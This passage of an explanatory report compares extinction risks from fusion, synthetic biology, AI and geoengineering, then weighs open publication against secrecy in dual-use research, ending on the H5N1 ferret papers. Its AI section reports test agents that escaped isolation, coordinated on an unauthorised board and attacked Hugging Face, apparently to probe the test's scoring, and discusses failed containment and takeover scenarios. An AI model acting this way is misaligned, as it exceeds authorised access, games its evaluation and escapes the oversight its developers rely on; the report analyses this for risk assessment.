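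The two views conflict less than they seem to. Attacking outlying equipment is safer than attacking the reactor, so Glaser and Goldston are probably right that production could be stopped safely. But someone would have to decide to do so within weeks, and the Iranian case gives little reason to expect that.

Earlier detection would help. Glaser and colleagues propose placing a one-tonne detector about 25 metres from the reactor to look for antineutrinos, particles that fission produces and that pass easily through shielding. Their simulations suggest it could confirm the production of a few kilograms of plutonium over 30 days. In their scenario the operator would have about one bomb's worth by then, so the detector would work best alongside frequent sampling of the blanket. *Panel on Nonproliferation and Safeguards Aspects of Fusion* (Glaser, 2025) advises designing reactors for inspection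 and involving the IAEA early. Both are much easier before companies have built a hundred plants.

One proposed safeguard is to enrich the blanket in lithium-6, the form of lithium that absorbs neutrons most readily. Ball and colleagues found that this would slow plutonium production, though production took more than a year only when lithium-6 made up over 20 per cent of the lithium, compared with about 7.5 per cent in nature. But lithium-6 is also useful in thermonuclear weapons. In *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment*, Ward, Pearson and colleagues (2026) note that countries have enriched lithium on an industrial scale only for weapons, and that a large power plant might need 100 tonnes. They suggest setting distinct enrichment levels to make misuse easier to spot, or using natural lithium, which would give up the protection that Ball and colleagues found. Slowing plutonium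 production should probably take priority, since lithium-6 improves a weapon only if its owner already has plutonium or enriched uranium.

The same is true of tritium, which increases the power of fission bombs but cannot make a bomb by itself. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) estimates that a plant supplying one gigawatt of electricity would need about 160 kg a year, whereas a large tritium laboratory in Germany holds about 40 grams. The paper also quotes a remark that no safeguards agreement mentions tritium. A plant would consume most of the tritium it made, and Ball and colleagues expect so little surplus that taking a significant amount could leave the plant short of fuel. Even so, accounting for tritium would close a gap in the rules.

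### Fusion against a baseline

According to Glaser, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2024, enough for more than 200,000 nuclear weapons. Fusion would therefore add little to what the existing nuclear powers could build. The added risk comes mainly from countries that have no bomb material now and might buy a fusion reactor.

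That risk is real. Ball and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of the 32 countries that have considered nuclear weapons drew up plans to use their civilian nuclear industry. But a fusion plant can contribute to extinction only if a government misuses it to build weapons, then fights a war that escalates until it kills everyone. Each step is uncertain, and existing weapons already account for most of the danger of such a war.

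Fusion might also reduce other risks. Baum argues that affordable fusion power could replace fossil fuels and supply the energy to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Fusion could also reduce the risk of nuclear proliferation if countries built inspected fusion plants instead of fission plants and their fuel-processing facilities. Fusion could therefore lower existential risk overall, but this depends on it becoming cheap, which nobody has shown it will.

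Hybrid reactors would weaken this case. They surround a fusion device with uranium or thorium to produce extra energy or fuel for fission plants. Glaser and Goldston conclude that hybrids would have the main risks of fission with reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. A government could reasonably support ordinary fusion reactors and still restrict hybrids.

Governments already apply different secrecy rules to different parts of fusion research. In 1958, they declassified research on magnetic fusion, which holds hot fuel in place with magnets. Parts of laser fusion stayed secret for longer. Laser fusion compresses a tiny pellet of fuel so quickly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart, and research on those conditions can reveal how thermonuclear weapons work. In 2012, Glaser and Goldston noted that aspects of this approach were still classified and left them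 out of their analysis. Governments could open the research that was mainly useful for power and still protect the part that overlapped with weapons design.

### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biology could cause a catastrophe if someone made or modified a dangerous pathogen and it escaped or was released on purpose, because infected people would spread it to others.

Those who could start such a disaster include governments with weapons programmes, small groups with apocalyptic aims, and researchers who make a mistake. Governments have the most money and trained staff, but also a strong reason not to release a disease that would reach their own population. Small groups might lack that restraint, though whether they could acquire the necessary skill is disputed.

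Threats of retaliation, which have helped to prevent nuclear war, would do less to prevent a biological attack. Harris and colleagues note that a biological attacker is harder to identify, and that attacking is generally easier than defending. They also describe considerable opposition among biologists to limits on access to research findings, whereas countries broadly agree that access to nuclear weapons technology should be restricted. Biology therefore starts with weaker controls than fusion, even though its products can spread by themselves.

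There are defences at each stage. Companies can check orders for synthetic DNA, laboratories can improve containment, and health agencies can look for unusual outbreaks. People can then isolate themselves and wear protective equipment while scientists develop vaccines. The main problem is speed, because a disease that spreads before people feel ill could reach many countries within weeks, and even the Covid vaccines took most of a year. Some engineered organisms might also evade immunity, which is the fear about "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror-image molecules.

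The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed mainly about whether anyone would survive such a pandemic. If some people did survive, synthetic biology could be a very likely cause of global catastrophe but a less likely cause of extinction.

### How much practical skill still protects people

Misusing biology requires tacit knowledge as well as written instructions. Some people think this barrier is strong because trained scientists often struggle to repeat an experiment from a published paper. Others think it is weak because suppliers now do much of the difficult work and an AI system can help someone diagnose a failed step.

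The best direct test so far, the randomised study of 153 novices, found no significant benefit from mid-2025 language models. This counts against claims that those models could turn almost anyone into a competent virologist. But a non-significant result can still be consistent with a substantial effect. If the novices had been split into two groups of about 76, and 4 people had succeeded in one group and 8 in the other, the second group's success rate would have been double the first's, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

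The study also tested novices, who are not the people most likely to succeed. An AI system might do little for someone who has never used a pipette but much more for a graduate student who needs advice on one unfamiliar technique. The models tested are also now more than a year old. The study gives good reason to doubt that AI had removed the skill barrier by mid-2025, but much weaker reason to expect the barrier to last.

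### AI: misuse and loss of control

AI can contribute to catastrophe through misuse, accident and structural risk. Cyberattack is the form of misuse with the clearest recent evidence. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, which is above "High" in its safety framework. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

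A company has some commercial interest in making its product sound powerful, but this designation also came with limits on who could use the product, so it was not just advertising. The designation concerns attacks on computers and does not mean that the model could cause human extinction. A severe cyberattack could cut off electricity, food deliveries and medical care in many places at once, but most people would probably survive, and engineers could rebuild the damaged systems. A cyberattack would be more dangerous combined with another threat, for example if it interfered with nuclear powers' warning systems during a crisis.

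Loss of control is the more direct route to extinction. In Baum's example, people program a highly intelligent AI system to excel at chess, and it converts the whole planet into a computer to calculate better moves, which kills everyone. The danger comes from a narrow goal combined with enough power to pursue it regardless of the harm, not from any programmed hatred of people. The example is deliberately extreme, and it assumes that an AI system could become vastly more capable than people, which is one of the main points in dispute.

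A real incident in July 2026 resembled the first part of this story on a small scale. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring system worked. As in Baum's example, the agents pursued a narrow goal in a way their developers had not intended.

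The incident also suggests how much time people might have to respond. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July the company found that its agents had likely been responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. In the nine days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's finding, a more capable system that was trying to spread could have copied itself to other computers. Containment and monitoring are among the main defences against loss of control. In this case, containment failed and OpenAI was slow to trace the attack to its own agents.

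### Reasons to doubt that the incident bears on extinction

Sceptics have good reasons not to treat the July attack as a rehearsal for human extinction. The agents had been set to break into computers as part of a hacking test, so although they chose an unauthorised target, they did not have to develop a hostile aim of their own. They also did nothing that would have helped them to kill people, and they depended on data centres that people could switch off.

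Some sceptics also doubt that current methods can lead to the kind of system in Baum's example. The magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, incidents like this one might remain a serious security problem without becoming an existential risk. But this is uncertain, because an AI system could be weak at some things people find easy and still be far better than people at hacking or persuasion.

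Of the three layers of defence, the incident is mainly evidence about prevention. It makes it more likely that some AI system will escape its limits, but it is weak evidence about whether the result would become global, and weaker evidence about whether anyone would survive. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would be very hard to control, and that an incident like this was twice as likely in that case, should raise their estimate to about 18 per cent. This is a real change, but still far from a prediction of extinction.

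The structural risk from AI arises from competition, even if no system escapes human control. Developers that fear falling behind a rival have a reason to spend less time on safety, even if each would prefer that everybody slowed down. Governments face a similar problem with military uses. These pressures make the other dangers worse because they encourage developers to release systems sooner and test them less thoroughly.

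### Geoengineering and the double catastrophe

Particles in the upper atmosphere last about five to ten years, so a geoengineering programme would have to keep replacing them. Baum notes that the rapid warming if the programme stopped would be hard to adapt to. Farmers might not know which crops to plant because the suitable ones would keep changing.

A responsible operator would have every reason to continue the injections, but Baum worries about a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic stops them and rapid warming then hits people already struggling to survive. He thinks this could cause extinction. Operators could resume the injections in the few years before all the particles were gone, but only if they still had the aircraft, fuel and organisation.

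The risk grows with the length of the programme. Baum cites an analysis that put the chance of nuclear war at between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year. Over 200 years, those rates give a chance of between 18 and 87 per cent of at least one nuclear war. The chance that nuclear war abruptly halts the programme is lower, because some wars would leave it intact. But other disasters could also stop the injections, and global warming could last much longer than 200 years.

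Baum suggests that if civilisation could endure ordinary warming but not the sudden warming that would follow an abrupt halt to geoengineering, it should avoid geoengineering, however painful the ordinary warming became. This conclusion depends heavily on both assumptions. He also describes possible climates in which heat and humidity together would at times be too great for people to survive outdoors across much of the world's land. In such a climate, doing without geoengineering might be the greater risk. Reducing emissions helps in either case because it limits both kinds of warming.

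Geoengineering also differs from a biological attack in who could start it. A state or group of states would almost certainly have to run it, because it would take a continuing programme that other countries could see. Baum calls the method relatively affordable, so one large country might try it without general agreement.

### How the risks interact

Geoengineering is the clearest example of a technology that makes other disasters worse, but AI, synthetic biology and fusion also affect other risks. Fusion power could reduce global warming, which would make geoengineering less tempting. Synthetic biology could help prevent natural pandemics. AI might make engineered pathogens easier to produce, or help scientists develop vaccines faster.

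Desperate conditions can also make a gamble on new technology look worthwhile. Baum suggests that reducing emissions or poverty could therefore lower the risk from AI. This would work better if governments decided whether to build advanced AI after weighing the alternatives, because companies developing it for profit have reasons to continue even when the world is doing well.

Such interactions can cause double counting. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of extinction this century is zero with neither AI nor synthetic biology, 1 per cent with synthetic biology alone, 3 per cent with AI alone and 6 per cent with both. The separate risks add up to 4 per cent, and the other 2 percentage points come from disasters that require both technologies, such as a pandemic that someone could cause only with help from AI. Counting those 2 points under each technology would give a total of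 8 per cent instead of 6.

Adding AI to a world that already has synthetic biology raises the risk from 1 to 6 per cent, so AI scores 5 percentage points. Adding synthetic biology to a world that already has AI raises the risk from 3 to 6 per cent, so synthetic biology scores 3 points. The scores total 8 points, although the whole risk is 6 per cent, because both scores include the 2 points of risk that arise only when the two technologies exist together.

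How people classify disasters can change the ranking. AI and synthetic biology tie at 3 points each if AI-assisted pandemics count as biological disasters, but AI leads 5 points to 1 if they count as AI disasters. Forecasters who give separate estimates for AI and engineered pathogens may classify these pandemics differently from one another without realising it.

Dividing the shared risk equally would give AI 4 points and synthetic biology 2, which avoids counting any risk twice. But someone deciding whether to restrain AI needs to know the full 5 points, since that is how much risk would disappear if nobody had AI. The best solution is to report the shared risk separately, which also helps policymakers avoid counting the same reduction twice. A perfect safeguard on AI models and a perfect check on DNA orders might each remove the same 2 points, so having both would not remove 4. Using both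 would still help in practice, because neither would be perfect.

An interaction can also lower the total. If AI improved vaccines so much that the risk with both technologies was 3.5 per cent, AI's score would be 2.5 points and synthetic biology's would be 0.5. Adding the scores would give 3 points, which understates the total.

### Where this leaves the order

AI probably belongs at the top of a ranking by extinction risk because it is the only one of the four technologies that might itself act against people's attempts to stop it or hide from it. It is also the most uncertain risk, since that argument relies on abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Synthetic biology comes next, because its route to global catastrophe requires fewer assumptions, but a disease is less likely to kill everyone since it does not search for survivors.

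Geoengineering is hard to rank because its risk depends so much on how often other disasters happen. It might add very little risk in a peaceful, well-governed world. Fusion power belongs at the bottom of the ranking, even if the more worrying estimates of how quickly a reactor could make plutonium are right.

| | Fusion power | Synthetic biology | AI | Stratospheric geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
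| Who could start a catastrophe | A government that misuses a reactor | Governments, careless laboratories, perhaps small groups | Users, developers or the systems themselves | A state or group of states |
| How the harm would spread | Through nuclear weapons and war | By infection | Through computer networks, and by copying | Through the climate |
| Time to respond | Weeks to years before the first bomb's worth | Perhaps weeks | Perhaps days | A few years after a halt |
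| Main defences | Inspection, reactor design, switching off the plant | DNA checks, containment, monitoring, isolation, vaccines | Limits on access, containment, monitoring | Resuming injections, reducing emissions |
| Effect on other risks | Less warming, but another source of bomb material | Fewer natural pandemics | Easier cyberattacks and perhaps pathogens, but possibly faster vaccines | Less warming, but worse consequences from war or pandemic |
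| Likely contribution to extinction risk | Very small, possibly negative | Substantial but disputed | Probably the largest, and the least certain | Small unless another disaster stops it |

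## When open research makes the world safer and when it adds danger

Governments could declassify magnetic fusion research and keep parts of laser fusion secret, but much dual-use research is harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts. The same paper can help attackers cause harm and help defenders prevent it, and publishing it raises the total risk if it enables more harm than it prevents.

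### The case for openness

The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) is one of the fullest official defences of openness. American officials feared that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American research, and a panel led by the physicist Dale Corson considered whether tighter controls would help.

The panel argued that open publication lets the world's best critics find logical errors and unjustified conclusions in new ideas. This matters for catastrophic risk because safety arguments can be wrong. Giddings and Mangano could fill the gap in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider because physicists everywhere could read that case. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb worked in secret, so fewer people had a chance to notice their mistake about lithium.

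Openness also speeds up science, since researchers can build on each other's work and sometimes solve a problem with a method from an unrelated field. In the panel's example, free sharing of information about the transistor in the early 1950s greatly stimulated the American electronics and computer industries. Faster science can produce defences as well as threats. Nobody can write a software fix or develop a vaccine for a danger they don't know about, and a public warning reaches defenders the discoverer wouldn't have thought to contact.

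The panel called its preferred strategy "security by accomplishment", which means staying ahead of a rival instead of keeping secrets from it. It cited radar, which was ready just in time to help defend Britain in the Second World War. But wartime radar research was secret, so this example is better evidence for the value of scientific talent than for the value of openness.

Open research also lets rival governments see each other's work, which gives them less reason to assume the worst and start a race. American scientists who visited the Soviet Union, for example, came home with informed views of Soviet science.

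Finally, openness spreads power. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, warn that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over advances in AI. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, add that outsiders can't hold laboratories accountable without knowing what they are working on. Anyone who counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe should give these points some weight.

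Corson's panel examined cases in which the United States had lost technology critical to its security, and found no documented case that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The technology was lost mainly through equipment sales, espionage, illegal trade and transfers through third countries. This is good evidence that journals were not the main source of the losses, but weaker evidence that they did no harm, because a stolen machine is much easier to trace than knowledge gained gradually from reading thousands of papers. The panel thought that a substantial volume of information had reached the Soviet Union through open science.

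### The case for holding back

A laboratory cannot take back a published paper, so it makes sense to delay publication when the danger is unclear and somebody is using the time to study it.

Secrecy rarely lasts, however. The National Academies pointed out that information leaks and that others eventually make the same discoveries. Using the atomic bomb would have revealed its basic character even if spies had not passed on its secrets. Once one country has shown that something is possible, others can confidently start their own programmes. Withholding research usually delays others, and how much the delay helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

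Openness can also make a race more dangerous. A careful company that is two years ahead of its rivals can spend one year on safety tests and still finish first. If it publishes its methods and its lead shrinks to six months, it has to choose between the tests and the lead. The panel was less worried about helping rivals because it expected American industry to absorb new ideas faster than Soviet industry. That might keep the United States ahead, but it wouldn't make the race safer.

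### The Corson panel's rule

The panel recommended no restrictions on access or communication for any university research unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or is dual use and involves methods of production.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
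- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any other possible sources are friendly nations with equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies, identical antibodies that laboratories produce in quantity, met the first condition. But the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance, and concluded that it should be free of controls. Aerodynamic design had obvious military uses but was evolving too slowly to give the Soviet Union much of an advantage soon. The case for some control was clearest in part of microelectronics, where university research was merging with manufacturing.

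Even when a technology met all four conditions, the limits could be mild. The panel wanted the government to consider classifying work it had funded if that work would demonstrably lead to military products soon. Otherwise, the government could at most exclude citizens of certain countries from a project and ask to see manuscripts when researchers submitted them to a journal. Officials could then request changes within 60 days but could not order them. The government would also have to keep a record of its restrictions so that people could later judge their effects.

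The panel worried more about practical know-how, such as the "recipe" for manufacturing a product, than about published results. Visitors acquire this know-how by working in a laboratory for a long time. It is close to the tacit knowledge that Tucker's contributors thought most terrorists could not acquire. If the panel was right, restricting papers can miss the more important way knowledge spreads.

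According to the Federation of American Scientists, President Reagan later cited Corson in a directive that seemed to affirm that fundamental research should stay as unrestricted as possible, but the directive reflected the panel's advice imperfectly.

### Which conditions still apply

The fourth condition applies best to existential risk. Withholding information achieves little if attackers can get it elsewhere. This is the question of marginal risk, although the sources now include companies and individuals as well as governments.

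The second condition also applies if "military uses" is replaced with "uses that could cause a global catastrophe". Its emphasis on production methods still makes sense, because a recipe usually helps an attacker more than a general principle does.

Only part of the first condition applies. A short path from discovery to use leaves defenders little time, which is a good reason for caution. But a technology that develops slowly can still be dangerous if more people become able to afford it. The panel could ignore this because it was concerned with a superpower that already had the money and scientists.

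The third condition mostly fits the Cold War, because it is based on one known adversary who wants an advantage. A pathogen that would kill its users along with everyone else gives no army an advantage, so research on it would not meet this condition and would stay unrestricted. The condition also leaves out accidents, which can happen in a friendly country's laboratory. A replacement condition might be that publication would significantly increase anyone's ability to cause a global catastrophe, on purpose or by mistake. The panel knew that its focus was narrow and noted that problems involving other countries might eventually overshadow the Soviet one.

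Requiring all four conditions also favours openness when officials are unsure. Suppose a project meets all four, and officials have a 90 per cent chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. They will recognise that it meets all four only 66 per cent of the time and leave it unrestricted the other 34 per cent. That error rate may be acceptable when a mistake gives a rival a better microchip, but less so when it could help someone start a pandemic.

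Security by accomplishment has a similar limit. A country can stay ahead of a rival state, but being more advanced than a terrorist group is no protection unless the advances include a working defence.

### Swire's model of disclosure

People in computer security often say there is "no security through obscurity", while a slogan from the Second World War warned that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) argues that each is right in different circumstances. He sorts cases by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

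| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell trusted defenders |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: publishing changes little | Military: keep it secret |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. An army that hides its minefields may surprise an enemy who has only one chance to cross. But hackers can easily probe a firewall thousands of times and learn from each attempt, so hiding its design gives much less protection. Swire found the same pattern in mass-market software and encryption.

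The value of publishing a weakness also depends on how defenders are organised. An army knows who its members are and can order them to improve their defences, so it gains little from telling the public. Software has millions of users whom nobody commands, and often the only way to reach them all is a public warning that attackers can also read.

On this reasoning, secrecy should protect better against engineered pathogens than against computer attacks, because each attempt to release a pathogen is costly and risky. The argument is weaker if an attacker can test a design safely in a laboratory, since they would then need fewer attempts in public. With fewer attempts, defenders also have fewer chances to learn, and they would have no chance to learn from an attack that killed everyone.

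Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because it uses high and low ratings instead of numbers. Those ratings are enough when disclosure clearly helps one side much more than the other, but when it helps both a great deal, the answer depends on which effect is larger.

### When more attacks can mean less harm

Suppose an attack would do 100 units of damage and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is 1 unit a year. Publishing a paper about the weakness the attack exploits raises the yearly chance to 1.5 per cent but also helps defenders reduce the damage.

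| Decision | Yearly chance of attack | Damage per attack | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 1.0% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Publish, and damage falls by 40% | 1.5% | 60 | 0.9 |
| Publish, and damage falls by 20% | 1.5% | 80 | 1.2 |
| Tell only defenders, and damage falls by 40% | 1.0% | 60 | 0.6 |

Publishing is better than silence only if it reduces the damage by more than a third. Telling only the defenders is better still, as long as they can keep the secret and the discoverer knows who they are.

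Whether publication makes the world safer can depend on timing, because attackers may be able to use a paper at once, while defenders need years to build and distribute a remedy. If the chance of attack rises immediately but the 40 per cent reduction takes five years to arrive, publication adds 0.5 units of harm in each of those years, or 2.5 in total. After that it reduces harm by only 0.1 units a year, so offsetting the added harm takes another 25 years. Giving defenders a head start before publication avoids most of this harm.

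Existential risk can also rise while expected harm falls. Suppose 1 attack in 1,000 would kill everyone, and the new defences work only against the other 999. Publication then raises the yearly chance of extinction by half, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 67,000, even if it reduces average damage by 40 per cent.

### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed much of the case for openness from computer security, where it is unusually strong. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the fix removes the flaw completely. Users' computers may install the fix automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding a flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

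Physical systems are harder to repair than software. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. He wrote that the only simple and complete remedy was to replace the system with one that had no master key, which would have had to be done by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he was following the customs of computer security.

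Some dangers have no adequate remedy. There is still no vaccine against HIV, for example, so even detailed knowledge of a virus may not lead to one. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether scientists should have published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan could have used it to threaten each other's cities, but a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that nuclear weapons can deter an attack, which is different from defending against one.

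The bunker example may apply to some defences against disease. Air filters and protective suits work against many pathogens, so the people who make them don't need instructions for producing a particular one. When the best defences are general like these, publishing the details of a threat does less to protect people.

Harmful uses of AI often exploit social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and flagging many genuine ones. Attackers can also practise against a detector. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced the fake news generator Grover, found that articles that got past Grover's detector were harder to detect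 afterwards, unless the detector trained on many new examples.

How much attackers gain from publication depends on what they could already do. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Suppose that of 1,000 hostile groups, 900 couldn't use a result even if they read it, 90 could use it but not discover it, and 10 could discover it themselves. Publication raises the number of groups with the capability from 10 to 100. The argument that the most capable states would find the result anyway applies only to the 10, not to the 90 that gain the capability from publication.

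Researchers can sometimes publish only the part of their work that helps defenders most. A general insight mainly helps experts, while people with less skill can use working code. Releasing an AI model's weights helps people who could not afford to train it, which is one reason open-weight models are controversial.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, for a significant fraction of AI research that could be misused, publication makes misuse worse. They reasoned from examples and did not count attacks or defences. Their framework leaves out structural risks such as races, and benefits such as economic growth, so a paper could increase misuse and still be worth publishing.

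### How the balance changes with scale

Open research makes attackers and defenders more capable at the same time. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study the closely related question of what happens when both sides invest more. They find that greater investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

In their model of computer security, a system has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them at random, and defenders independently find and fix *D*. The number of flaws that attackers can expect to find and defenders to miss is

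*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can expect to exploit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so attackers gain from extra effort. Later, few flaws remain that only attackers know about. The same can happen in a land war. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed it.

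This pattern holds only if defenders can eventually cover every weak point and win wherever they have full coverage. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first requirement. If defenders fire one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, then on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through. If both sides spend more, so that 1,000 interceptors face 1,000 missiles, 200 get through and the attack is worse.

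They left attacks with pathogens to future work. Protecting against every pathogen someone might design looks impossible if each one needs its own vaccine. Full coverage is more plausible with defences that work against many diseases at once, such as clean air and protective equipment. The value of openness in biology may therefore depend on whether such defences come first.

Even where defence improves with scale, it may need to be nearly perfect. If defenders and attackers each find 99 of a system's 100 flaws, the defenders miss only one, but there is a 99 per cent chance that the attackers know it. If a single flaw is enough for a catastrophe, attackers are almost as dangerous as before.

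The question is now practical for software. AI tools help both attackers and defenders find flaws, and OpenAI has already rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability as "Critical". Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may happen if they use similar tools. But their model leaves out new flaws added during the search. Programmers add them all the time, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

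### Information hazards

In 2011 Bostrom published a classification of information hazards. Some come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Others come from an idea, such as using a nuclear chain reaction to make a bomb, which can start a weapons programme even if nobody publishes a design. Attention hazards arise when someone points out the danger of information that is already public.

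Removing technical details from a paper helps with the first kind but may do little about the other two. Corson's panel similarly wrote that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists.

Deciding whether to publish a warning about misuse is especially difficult. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a warning is redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, because defenders already know about it. A warning is more valuable when there are many hidden weaknesses and defenders don't know where to look, but that is also when attackers learn the most from it. Privately warning the people who can fix the problem is often the best choice, if there are such people.

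### The unilateralist's curse

Often several groups make the same discovery, and any one of them can publish it. *The unilateralist's curse and the case for a principle of conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if each group acts on its own judgement, they will publish more often than they should, even if they all want what is best for everyone. This is because the discovery becomes public even if only the most optimistic group chooses to publish, and that group is the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

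Suppose ten groups have a result that would be harmful to publish, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent. With 50 groups, it is over 99 per cent. To keep the overall chance at 10 per cent among ten groups, each group would have to reduce its own chance of wrongly publishing to about 1 per cent.

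*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. EA Forum's examples of the unilateralist's curse are the introduction of rabbits to Australia and the possibility that one country might start geoengineering alone. Its suggested remedies are for groups to discuss a decision before acting, decide together, or defer to the others' judgement.

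The 65 per cent figure depends on the groups judging independently, but in practice they read the same papers and talk to each other. If they always reached the same conclusion, the chance of publication would be 10 per cent however many there were. In real cases the chance is probably between these two figures. Groups also learn from each other's decisions, and a group that knows nine others have held back has a good reason to reconsider.

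The calculation also assumes that publication is harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has often been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem of blocking beneficial papers. If each of the ten groups has a 90 per cent chance of recognising that a paper is beneficial, all ten will agree only 35 per cent of the time.

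A majority vote does much better in both cases. If six of the ten groups had to agree to publish, they would wrongly publish the harmful result about 1 time in 7,000 and wrongly block the beneficial one about 1 time in 600. These figures again assume independent judgements, and shared errors would make a vote much less reliable.

A group may also be tempted to publish because someone else probably will. In the example, the chance that at least one of the other nine publishes is 61 per cent, so holding back still leaves a 39 per cent chance that the result stays private. If all ten groups publish for this reason, the result is certain to come out. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That works well in a field that can agree on a rule, but less well when a determined rival is about to publish regardless,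 in which case Corson's fourth condition is the better guide.

A group that makes a dangerous discovery often doesn't know who else has made it, so consulting others risks spreading it. If the group describes the discovery to nine other groups, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is almost 9 per cent. Consulting only three groups keeps that to about 3 per cent and still provides a check on the discoverer's judgement.

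## Decisions to publish or forgo dangerous biology

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin and Tokyo separately made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The US government had funded both projects without deciding what should happen to a result like this.

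### The bird flu papers

Fouchier announced his result at a conference and, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. US officials asked for the opinion of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could advise the journals but not overrule them.

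In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the authors to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board's main reason was that it thought the risk of misuse outweighed the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds. The board still wanted people with a legitimate need to receive the details, which in Swire's terms meant telling trusted defenders and nobody else.

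The board reversed its advice against full publication after about three months. Following a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised manuscripts. In March, the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

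The board changed its mind partly because the revised papers made the viruses look less dangerous. Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, gave a more practical reason. There was no good international system for sending the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Without that system, the board could no longer recommend telling only the defenders, so it had to choose between telling everyone and telling hardly anyone.

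*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis et al., 2019) notes that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural bird flu, though not all in one strain. They might eventually combine naturally, and health agencies that knew the details could look for the mutations in samples from birds. This was a good reason to tell the agencies but a weaker reason to tell everyone, and the split vote suggests that a third of the board did not think it justified publishing Fouchier's paper.

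The dispute also came too late to prevent the risk of an accident, because the viruses already existed. In January 2012 the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop similar experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. During that year, scientists argued less about the papers and more about whether anyone should do such work.

### Two estimates of the accident risk

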